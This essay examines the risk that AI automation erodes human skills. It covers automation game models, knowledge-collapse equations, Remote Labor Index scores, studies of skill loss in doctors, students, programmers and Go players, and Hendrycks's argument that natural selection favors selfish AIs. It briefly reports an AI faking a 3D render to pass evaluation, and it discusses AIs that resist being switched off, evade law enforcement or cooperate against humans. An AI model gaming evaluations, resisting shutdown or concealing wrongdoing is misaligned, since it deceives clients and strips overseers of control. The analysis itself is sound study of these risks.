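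Chess is close to the best case for this reply. The rules stay the same, everyone agrees on who has won, and a program can learn from millions of games against itself, so a human partner can contribute only better moves. The reply should also apply to similar work, such as routing lorries or forecasting electricity demand. It applies less well to a hospital, where somebody has to decide whether to spend money on hip replacements or on premature babies. No score settles that question, and patients have a claim to take part in the decision however good the AI's advice is. People therefore still have a role, but it doesn't require much skill. A hospital board could choose each year from options an AI system had drawn up while gradually losing its understanding of medicine.

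Chess is also an awkward example for the later steps of the argument, since so many people still study it.

### Handovers that each firm chooses

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that organizations may "voluntarily" cede control to AI systems. Each decision is voluntary, since nobody forces a firm to automate its accounts department, but the overall result may not be. A small game with invented numbers shows why. Two rival firms each choose whether to keep human-run operations or to automate. The first number in each cell is firm A's profit and the second is firm B's.

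| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its people, A earns 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A earns 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A earns more by automating, and the same is true for B. Both freely choose to automate and earn 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they could have earned by holding back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

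Numbers like these are easy to write down, but it is harder to explain why automation should leave both firms poorer. If it only cuts costs, and competition forces the firms to pass the savings on to customers, the firms may lose money but the public gains. Hendrycks and colleagues say the incentives are "incompatible with what would make everyone better off", but they don't give the payoffs or explain where the loss comes from.

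Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offer one possible source. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces the sales of its whole industry. Let w be the wage for a task, c the cost of having AI do it, and s = w − c the saving. The industry loses sales for each automated task of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. In an industry of N equal firms, the firm that automates keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest. If AI is equally easy to introduce for every task, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma whenever

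ℓ/N < s < ℓ

because automating then pays for each firm separately and costs them money as a group.

The invented numbers in the table fit this model, with two firms, a saving of 3 and lost sales of 4. A firm that automates alone saves 3 and bears half of the lost sales, so its profit rises from 3 to 4, while its rival's falls from 3 to 1. When both automate, each saves 3 and loses 4. Every firm in the model foresees the fall in sales and automates anyway. More competition worsens the problem because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist bears all of them, so it automates no more than is good for its profits.

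The strict dilemma arises only if AI is not too much cheaper than people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate their results with AI that costs 30% of the wage, workers who spend half their income in the industry, and workers who recover 30% of their lost pay. Automation then saves 70% of the wage and reduces the industry's sales by 35% of the wage. If AI is equally easy to introduce for every task, the firms as a group gain by automating. They would end up worse off than if none had automated only if AI cost more than 65% of the wage. If each further task is harder to automate than the one before, people keep some of the work. In an industry with very many firms, the firms then automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits, and on these figures the excess cancels the whole gain.

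The result reverses if people who lose their jobs find better-paid ones, so that η is greater than 1. Automation then increases sales, but firms automate too little because each captures only a fraction of the increase. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see little evidence that this is happening with AI, and note that workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting cuts in earnings.

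The case of very cheap AI is the most instructive for enfeeblement. If AI cost almost nothing and were easy to introduce, even firms that cooperated perfectly would automate everything, because they would all profit from it. The firms would face no dilemma, but apprentices would still have no jobs. The model doesn't include learning, and the only losses in it are lost sales. It supports the claim that competition can push firms to automate more than they would like, but skills could disappear just as fast in an industry where every owner was pleased with the outcome.

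A firm in this kind of race may know exactly where the race leads and still be unable to stop it alone. A household that hands tasks over for convenience is in a different position, because it could stop at any time but may never notice a reason to. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this second possibility in their section on evolutionary pressures, where they suggest that people could drift into a world beyond their control without any conscious decision. The word "voluntary" covers both cases, but in neither did people consider an enfeebled society and choose it.

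### From lost jobs to lost knowledge

Hendrycks and Mazeika give no reason why displaced people should find it hard to return to partly automated industries, but *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) contains one. It argues that once machines have human-level abilities, tacit knowledge will probably be quicker to pass to a machine than to another human, and easier to spread from there. This would affect even jobs that depend on such knowledge, which people might be expected to keep longest. A woman who retrains as a piano tuner at fifty, for example, would then compete with a system that had learned the trade faster and could tune pianos in many towns at once.

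The same paper lists jobs that people might keep anyway. Laws protect some, customers may prefer a human therapist, and audiences for sport and the arts care who is performing. Most of these exceptions would do little to preserve humanity's ability to run itself, but the legal protections might. If a country allowed only humans to judge criminal cases and expected them to understand their verdicts, it would need people to keep studying criminal law.

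Economists have examined the next step, from weaker reasons to learn to lost know-how, much more carefully than the Center for AI Safety has. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge from knowledge of a particular case. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a short summary of their work, gives the example of an investor who needs to know how stocks differ from bonds, which is general, and how much risk she can stand, which is particular to her. People usually learn both at once, and in doing so they add to the general knowledge that everyone else draws on. If an AI system simply tells the investor what to buy, she is spared the effort of learning and adds nothing to that general knowledge.

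Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the mechanism to a simple equation, which in slightly different notation is

G′ = (1 − δ)G + be

Here G is this year's stock of general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and G′ is next year's. A fraction δ of the stock is lost each year, people put in an amount of effort e, and each unit of effort adds b to the stock. The stock settles where losses and additions balance, at G = be/δ. If 5% of general knowledge is lost each year and effort adds 0.04, the stock settles at 0.8. If good AI advice leads people to halve their effort, it settles at 0.4.

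This decline becomes a collapse only if general knowledge and knowledge of one's own case are worth more together than apart. For example, a list of symptoms means little to someone who knows no medicine. As general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from thinking about their own cases, so they do less of it and general knowledge shrinks further. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, general knowledge eventually vanishes if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough in response, even though everyone still receives excellent personal advice.

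In this model, people learn less because the advice is good, and each of them deprives the others of a contribution too small to notice. This can happen without anyone losing a job or fearing a competitor, so convenience, like competition, can produce a result that nobody chose. The model provides much of the missing explanation of how the overview's "few incentives" could lead to its "lost our know-how", although Acemoglu and colleagues released it in a working paper, without peer review.

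Whether a collapse follows depends on how strongly people's effort responds to better AI, and Kallel and El Louadi note that the original paper contains no estimate of this. Professional norms, curiosity or institutional duty might keep effort up. People might also put the effort they save into harder problems and add to general knowledge that way. If people did this systematically, Kallel and El Louadi write, the central mechanism would fail. They also expect the response to vary between fields. That seems right, and it is some cause for concern. Curiosity will probably sustain astronomy, but it is less likely to supply enough people who understand sewage treatment, because learning in that field has always depended more on a salary.

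They also question the model's assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge of its own, but this criticism does less to weaken the case for enfeeblement. If AI can do so, the stock of knowledge might keep growing after people stopped contributing, and the collapse in the model might never come. Enfeeblement, however, concerns what people know. A society whose AI systems understood medicine better every year while its people understood it less would avoid the economists' problem but still have the one that worries Hendrycks.

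Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts, each of which makes a single choice of effort, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people want. In reality, generations overlap, and older people who learned a trade before AI could teach it to the young. This would delay the loss of skill by decades, and a few enthusiasts in each generation might preserve a skill for much longer. However, this depends on young people being willing to learn, which is in doubt.

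### Skills kept in reserve

Even if most people stopped learning a trade, a firm or a state might pay a few to keep practicing it in case the AI systems fail. This objection challenges the last steps of the argument, where know-how disappears and going back becomes infeasible. Section 3.2.2 does not address it. The overview's reasons why dependence would be hard to reverse appear mostly in its story of an autonomous economy and its answer about shutting AI systems down.

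Firms face a problem like the one in the two-firm game. Suppose a crew able to run the grid by hand would cost a power company $10 million a year. Without the crew, a failure every fifty years would cost the public $2 billion and the company $200 million, for an expected annual cost of $40 million to the public and $4 million to the company. The crew is well worth having, but the company will not pay for it because the crew would cost the company more than it saved. A firm that paid for one out of public spirit would have higher costs than its rivals.

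A government could pay for the crew itself or require every power company to have one, so that no company would be at a disadvantage. Governments also have rivals. In the overview's story "Automated Warfare", military leaders insist for years on keeping humans involved in major decisions, then phase them out because an enemy's machines might react faster. Those humans were slowing decisions down, but a reserve crew steps in only after a failure, so even a country in an arms race could keep one without falling behind.

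Insurance of this kind therefore looks feasible for a limited number of vital skills, provided that somebody decides which ones while people who have them can still teach them. The crew would need regular practice on the real system, because people forget procedures they don't use. It would also need a system that people can operate. If AI systems redesign the grid to run at their own speed, as the overview's point about growing complexity suggests they might, a crew trained on the old grid could be well practiced and still not know how to operate the new one.

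## Evidence on automation and skill loss

The 2022 and 2023 passages on enfeeblement contain no measurements. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument. Some have measured how much paid work AI systems can do without help, and others have measured how well people perform without AI after using it for a while. Scores in the first kind of study have risen so quickly that a figure from early 2026 is already out of date. There are fewer studies of skill, and their results are mixed.

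### How much paid work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how far automation has progressed by measuring how often AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, can complete real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI produced the index together. Mazeika and Hendrycks, who had earlier written about enfeeblement, helped to build it.

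The team kept 240 of the 550 projects it began with, according to Scale Labs' results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. Each includes a written brief, the client's files, the professional's finished work, and a record of how long the work took and what it cost. The median time for a person to complete a project was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. One client wants a model of her engagement ring with a different stone. Another, a tree-care company, needs a one-minute cartoon advertisement to go with a voiceover.

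Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among the evaluators.

The best agent at the launch in 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8% about eight months later. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

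| AI system | Automation rate | Who published the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | Center for AI Safety and Scale |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety and Scale |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety and Scale |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety and Scale |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety and Scale |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
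| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The last three figures need more caution than the others, because Anthropic published them to show how its new product compared with a rival's and with its own older models. Some of the earlier rise, from 2.5% to 15.8%, may also come from larger budgets and better tools. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By the time of Fable 5, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and the agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI system to criticize their drafts. But an employer deciding whether to automate would use these improvements too.

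These budgets also allow a rough estimate of cost, which the overview's argument largely left out. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, since roughly five out of six attempts failed. The average human price was about $630. At a success rate of 41.3%, each acceptable result would cost about $360, which is below the average human price but not below the median. These estimates exclude the pay of whoever sorts the good results from the bad.

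Human evaluators are still hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do their job and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts overall. On newer models, it ranked them in roughly the right order but passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with about 6% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with about 8%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. To catch the fake, someone has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at its geometry.

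The airline owner is in the same position and must know enough to tell good work from bad. A client who had never seen a proper 3D model might have paid for that bathroom. Automation therefore still relies on people with the skills it is supposed to make unnecessary, which gives firms a reason to keep some of those people. That reason would weaken if AI improved at judging work as quickly as it has improved at doing it.

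The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because Scale Labs excluded physical labour, work that involves talking to clients, and work whose success only shows over a long period. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests for the research group Epoch AI. They expect AI with higher scores to be more useful, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. The overview's scenario needs even more than that, because work such as running a waterworks isn't assigned as an eleven-hour project with a written brief.

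Epoch later tried AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned, on average, 65% of the points on a marking scheme. Their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job and failed on every task he tried. However, a research plan that earns two-thirds of the points may still be unusable.

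A broader survey suggests that this progress is spread widely. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI jumps suddenly from poor to good in a few kinds of work or improves gradually in many. It used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and found little evidence of jumps. The survey includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so it doesn't measure progress in manual work such as plumbing. Gradual progress gives people time to guard against enfeeblement by deciding which skills to protect, but it may never alarm them enough to do so.

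Hendrycks and colleagues imagined AI research making decades of progress in a few months. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that its new model had not crossed the company's second threshold for risks from autonomous AI, and Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate makes that decision hard to defend. At a factor of 1.9, two years of progress would take a little over one. That is a large effect, but people can still follow research at that speed, and the figure doesn't measure whether the researchers are becoming better or worse at their jobs.

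### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill to automation comes from colonoscopy. A doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyze the same video and mark anything suspicious. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

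Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish endoscopy centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the details. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648).

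The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be fairly small or very large. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If it is real, and if the patients were otherwise alike, then in about six of every hundred patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have caught.

However, the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. The same review points out that general trends, the season, or a change in the kind of patient could also explain the fall. For example, if the doctors tended to use the software for the patients they were most worried about, the unaided examinations would include more healthy people, with fewer adenomas to find.

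Even a real fall in the detection rate might not mean that doctors have lost know-how. Doctors who are used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may simply look less carefully when it is off. They would still recognize an adenoma if they noticed it, and a week of concentration might bring the detection rate back. A doctor who could no longer tell an adenoma from a harmless fold would have a much more serious problem, but the detection rate would be the same. The distinction hardly matters to patients, but it matters a great deal for enfeeblement, because doctors can still teach a skill they have become careless about but not one they have lost.

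A smaller Polish study of beginners found the opposite effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better when working independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. This study was also retrospective, and it included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference. Still, the result makes sense. A beginner doesn't yet know what to look for, and software that keeps pointing at adenomas gives her many more examples to learn from. Because an expert already knows what to look for, the software can mainly change how hard she looks.

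### Students and programmers who learned with AI

The evidence from school mathematics is stronger because it comes from a randomized trial. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The students, from about fifty classrooms, had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, a second with a version that drew on input from teachers and was designed to give hints rather than answers, and a third with only their usual materials.

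Students who used the ordinary chatbot got 48% more of the practice problems right than students who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* also reports the results for the hint-giving version, which are more encouraging but a little odd. Students who used that version got 127% more of the practice problems right, but did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone.

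So a careful design avoided the loss but produced no gain, despite strong results in the practice sessions. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the three groups in the wrong order, with the students who had no AI at the bottom. An employer who sees only the work that staff produce with AI is in much the same position. Their output may improve for years while their own ability stays the same or declines, and the employer could not tell this from the output.

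Adults with some expertise can miss out on learning in a similar way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, that half averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most if their job becomes checking what AI has written. The AI group finished slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

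Some programmers in the AI group handed over the whole task, and they finished quickly but learned little. Others asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions and then wrote the code themselves, and they scored much better on the quiz. The programmers weren't randomly assigned to these approaches, so perhaps the more curious ones asked more questions and would have learned more anyway. The experiment shows that people can finish a piece of work without learning from it, but it was too short to show whether they would have learned the library after a few more weeks of using it.

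Newer studies of schools mostly have similar findings, though some are still drafts. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes the June 2026 working paper "Faster Completion, Less Learning" as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without support or limits. Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

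One of these drafts, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", is about teachers. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the mathematics trial, and his colleagues followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 of their students in a chain of private schools in Turkey in 2025. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers seemed to be using AI to produce homework, lecture notes and lesson plans with very little effort, and that the quality was not good enough. The draft has not yet been peer reviewed, and one chain of private schools is a narrow sample. It is still relevant because teachers are supposed to pass skills on. A student who relies on AI can still learn from a good teacher, but she has fewer chances to do so if the teacher relies on it too.

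These trials suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. This is good news only if people choose the better way. Researchers and teachers built the hint-giving tutor, and students used it because the trial assigned it to them. A student with homework due in the morning can instead get the answer from an ordinary chatbot. This is the kind of choice the overview describes when it suggests that people give up functions "out of convenience," and a trial that assigns the tool can't show how often people would make it.

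### Go players after AlphaGo

The most hopeful evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. If people had no reason to learn a task that machines do better, professional Go should have declined after that.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found the reverse of skill loss in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning compared with the move the program would have chosen. After superhuman programs appeared, the quality of human play rose significantly. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better on average than earlier new moves.

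Like the Polish doctors' results, this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, but it covers seventy years rather than six months, so a passing trend is less of a worry. The study also uses a Go program to judge play, so a player who had memorized the openings the program rates highest would score well without understanding the game any better. Memorization may explain some of the improvement, but it only helps early in a game, because the number of possible positions soon becomes enormous.

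Go and colonoscopy probably differ mainly in what people have to do alone. A professional Go player may study with a program all week, but she has to play tournaments without it. If she relied on it too much to learn, she would start losing and find out within a few tournaments. The Polish doctors had acquired a useful machine, and nobody ranked them by how well they did without it. The Turkish students did face an exam, but after only four sessions, perhaps before they had realized how little they were learning.

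On this reading, superhuman AI doesn't destroy expertise as long as people still have to demonstrate it unaided and care about the result. Few occupations outside sport and games meet both conditions. A patient wants the adenoma found and has no reason to care whether the doctor or the software finds it. Hospitals could require doctors to do some examinations without AI and record how they performed, as a tournament does, but they would then have to explain to some patients why their examination was done without the software.

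### From individual skill to a society's know-how

All of these studies measure what particular people can do, but Hendrycks and colleagues are worried about society as a whole. A society can become enfeebled even if the people studied keep their skills, and it can avoid enfeeblement even if they lose them.

Suppose a country has 1,500 water engineers who each work for thirty years, with fifty joining and fifty retiring every year. AI then takes over most of the work, and only five people a year join the profession. After ten years there are 1,050 engineers, and after thirty there are 150. The country would have lost nine-tenths of its engineers, but a researcher who tested them every year might find no decline in skill, because those who remained could be as good as ever. Conversely, if every engineer became 20% worse at some task but the training colleges stayed full, the country would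 have a problem with quality, but it would still have plenty of people who understood its water supply and could teach others.

None of the trials on skill could have detected the first kind of loss, because their participants were all already learning or practising the skill. The doctors had chosen medicine before the software arrived, and the Turkish students had to take mathematics and had an exam at the end. To test the overview's claim that people may have few incentives to learn, a trial would have to change what people expect from the future. Researchers can take a chatbot away from a classroom, but they can't easily persuade half of the students that nobody will ever need them to know mathematics. The Go results come closest to testing the claim, since they cover the years after machines overtook people. But Go still has prizes for the best human players, an incentive that most trades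 lack.

The trials are relevant to the economic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which general knowledge collapses if good AI advice makes people cut their learning effort sharply enough. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot behaved as the model would predict, at least in direction. But the model lacks an estimate of how sharply people cut their effort, and a test score after four sessions doesn't provide one. The result for the hint-giving tutor also suggests that any such estimate may depend heavily on which tools people use.

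The studies also provide little evidence on whether a loss can be undone. To find out, the Polish researchers would have needed a third period in which the doctors worked without the software for several months. If detection then returned to 28%, the loss would look more like a lapse of attention. People often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so some recovery seems likely. But people who never had the skill need someone to teach them, and each year the water engineers' country has fewer people who can.

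Professional bodies and training colleges could collect the missing evidence without an experiment by counting how many people enter each essential trade, how many can do the work unaided, and how many can train others. A fall in recruitment would show up within a few years, long before the last experienced engineers retired. Its cause would be harder to identify than in a trial, since young people also avoid professions for other reasons, such as low pay or a bad reputation. But a government that waited until it was certain of the cause could have very few people left to teach the work.

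## The argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that people who noticed they were losing vital skills would take some of the work back, though in principle they could. AI systems compete for work, and companies copy the ones that do best. Hendrycks argues that after enough rounds of copying, the systems in use will be the ones that are good at spreading, whether or not anybody wanted the traits that made them spread. He wrote a short version for TIME magazine, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023).

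### Three conditions for natural selection

Natural selection doesn't depend on DNA, which Darwin didn't know about when he developed the theory. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions that any population might meet: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks calls these variation, retention and differential fitness, and he finds a counterpart of each in AI development.

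| Condition | Among lions | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Males differ in how they treat other males' cubs | Developers build many systems with different goals, abilities and training data |
| Retention | Cubs inherit genes from their parents | Developers base new systems on old ones, imitate rivals, or reuse the same designs and data |
| Differential fitness | Males that kill rivals' cubs leave more cubs of their own | People adopt and copy systems that are more accurate, cheaper or harder to switch off |

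His example of evolution in software is the web browser. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a large advantage by preventing users from removing it, but it was slow and insecure, and people stopped using it. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and moved to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design had spread to its main rival without biological reproduction.

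The first condition matters because many writers on AI risk have imagined a single all-powerful system, which would have no competitors. Hendrycks describes a fictional company, OpenMind, that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that hardly anyone else develops their own. Its trustworthy researchers then determine what nearly all advanced AI is like, so natural selection has almost no variation to act on. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable because companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, and a group of varied systems usually makes better decisions than one system alone.

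His critics mostly accept this part of the argument but dispute what follows from it. *The Selfish Machine*, a short online critique of his case, agrees that AI development meets all three conditions and cites the line of descent from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The equation tracks the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

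Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has and z̄ is the average for the population, so Δz̄ is the change in that average. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors, and E is the average over all individuals.

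Suppose half of all AI systems are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy (z = 0). The hard ones leave 1.2 successors each on average and the easy ones 0.8, perhaps because customers who try to give up a hard one find it too much trouble. If successors are just like their predecessors, the last term is zero. Average fitness is 1 and the covariance is 0.1, so the share of systems that are hard to switch off rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. If the advantage lasts, the share passes 90% after six generations, even though nobody set out to build such systems.

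### The special sense of "selfish"

Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. His examples include infanticidal lions and the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke is selfish only in that it spreads its own genetic information at another creature's expense, without any ill will toward the ant.

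An AI system can be selfish in the same way without wanting anything. In the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues call a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. By this definition, a system behaves selfishly when it does a job and leaves someone unemployed, even if it has no concept of a human. It also behaves selfishly when it helps researchers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well. A chatbot that says "ouch!" is selfish too, if people become fond of it and object when somebody proposes to delete it.

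Selfishness in this sense is compatible with self-sacrifice. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but she makes the genes she shares with her relatives more likely to survive. Hendrycks therefore also calls AI systems selfish if they help each other but not people. He adds that selfish agents won't always hoard power or preserve themselves, since an agent may spread further by giving its resources to successors. A system obsessed with making paperclips, a stock example in the literature on AI risk, would probably lose to rivals that don't use up resources on such a goal.

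One objection is that the definition covers any tool that saves labour. Power looms put weavers out of work, and because they did so cheaply, factory owners bought more of them. Looms therefore seem to count as selfish under the overview's definition. Hendrycks could reply that looms, unlike advanced AI systems, are not agents. He says that many things that evolve, such as car designs, pose no comparable risk for that reason. But if that is the difference, the danger comes from agency and capability, and the label "selfish" adds little.

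The broad definition makes the first premise easy to accept, since it means little more than that AI systems that take over human work will spread if employers like the results. Concluding that influential AI systems will lie to people or resist being switched off requires a narrower sense of "selfish" and more evidence. Hendrycks argues that a system with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second should outcompete the first whenever a crime is profitable and hard to detect. How often that happens depends on the police and the courts. A company that would be liable for its AI system's crimes has a good reason to buy one with the first rule.

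The broad sense is enough for enfeeblement, though, since people can lose a skill to a tool that never lies to them.

### How strong the selection is

The second premise is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. From the two premises, Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish, but in doing so he drops the "may". If selection tends to produce selfishness where it is dominant, the premises show only that influential AI agents may be selfish. How likely this is depends on how strong selection turns out to be.

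Hendrycks names three things that would make natural selection among AIs strong: rapid adaptation, many different AI systems, and intense competition among companies or countries. The speed of adaptation depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. In the TIME essay, he notes that biologists have seen meaningful evolution in fruit flies in fewer than ten generations, and he expects AI systems to change even faster. Variety matters because a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation, according to a theorem of the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. Competition matters because a company with no rivals can keep using an inferior system for years.

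Hendrycks argues that anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible has to show that AI systems will adapt slowly, be few in number, and face little competition. This is a fair challenge to someone who denies that selection will be strong, but it doesn't answer a critic who agrees that selection will be strong and expects it to produce obedient systems. The three factors determine how fast a population changes, but something else must determine the direction of the change. For example, a breeder who selects for tameness will get tame mice sooner than tame horses if she can raise ten generations of mice in the time it takes to raise one generation of horses.

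### Why cooperation might not protect people

Natural selection has also produced kindness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and people often make sacrifices to help strangers. Hendrycks argues that most of the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behavior would lead AI systems to cooperate with each other but not with people.

Reciprocity is the most familiar. In the textbook's discussion of information problems, Hendrycks uses a small game to show when it works. Helping another player lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. "Distinguishers" help everyone except players they know to be defectors, and "defectors" never help. Each player knows its partner's type with probability a. The table gives the row player's payoff.

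| | Partner distinguishes | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | b − c | −c(1 − a) |
| Defect | b(1 − a) | 0 |

Among distinguishers, a newcomer does better by distinguishing than by defecting if b − c is greater than b(1 − a), which simplifies to

a > c/b

If helping has a cost (c) of 2 and a benefit (b) of 10, distinguishing between partners is worthwhile as long as players recognize each other more than 20% of the time. If the benefit is only 1, c/b is 2. Since a probability can't be greater than 1, no amount of information about one's partner would then make cooperation worthwhile.

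Hendrycks argues that AI systems about as capable as humans might gain from working with them, but much more capable systems would gain very little. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens can do little for them.

However, the benefit that matters in evolution is being copied, and people currently decide which AI systems to copy. In that respect, people are the most valuable partners an AI system could have, and a system they find uncooperative is likely to have few successors. Hendrycks accepts that people would choose cooperative AI systems at first. His pessimism applies to a later stage, when AI systems run most processes and deal mainly with each other. So the failure of reciprocity can help explain why people would not regain control, but not how they lost it.

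Kin selection offers people less hope. Relatives share genes, so a gene for helping relatives can spread if the helper loses less than the recipient's gain multiplied by how closely the two are related. (Hendrycks's paper states this inequality backwards, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) AI systems share far more information with each other than with people. Hendrycks notes that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and cows have not benefited much from being related to people.

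Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, would help people only if groups that included people did better than groups made up only of AI systems. It can also make groups more hostile to each other, as with chimpanzees, which are often generous within their own troop but vicious to other troops.

More intelligent systems might be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AI systems apply them, and AI systems choose to act on them. Even if the first is true, he worries about the second. A utilitarian AI system, which aims to maximize total pleasure, might conclude that humans use too much space and energy and that digital minds could be happy using less of both. The worry is reasonable, but it shows only that nobody should count on moral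 AI systems being safe, not that they would be dangerous.

### Domestication as the better model

The most thorough criticism of the argument is *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry of Ghent University and Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen. They point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Aggression can help a wolf survive, but people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, so many breeds are meek and obedient.

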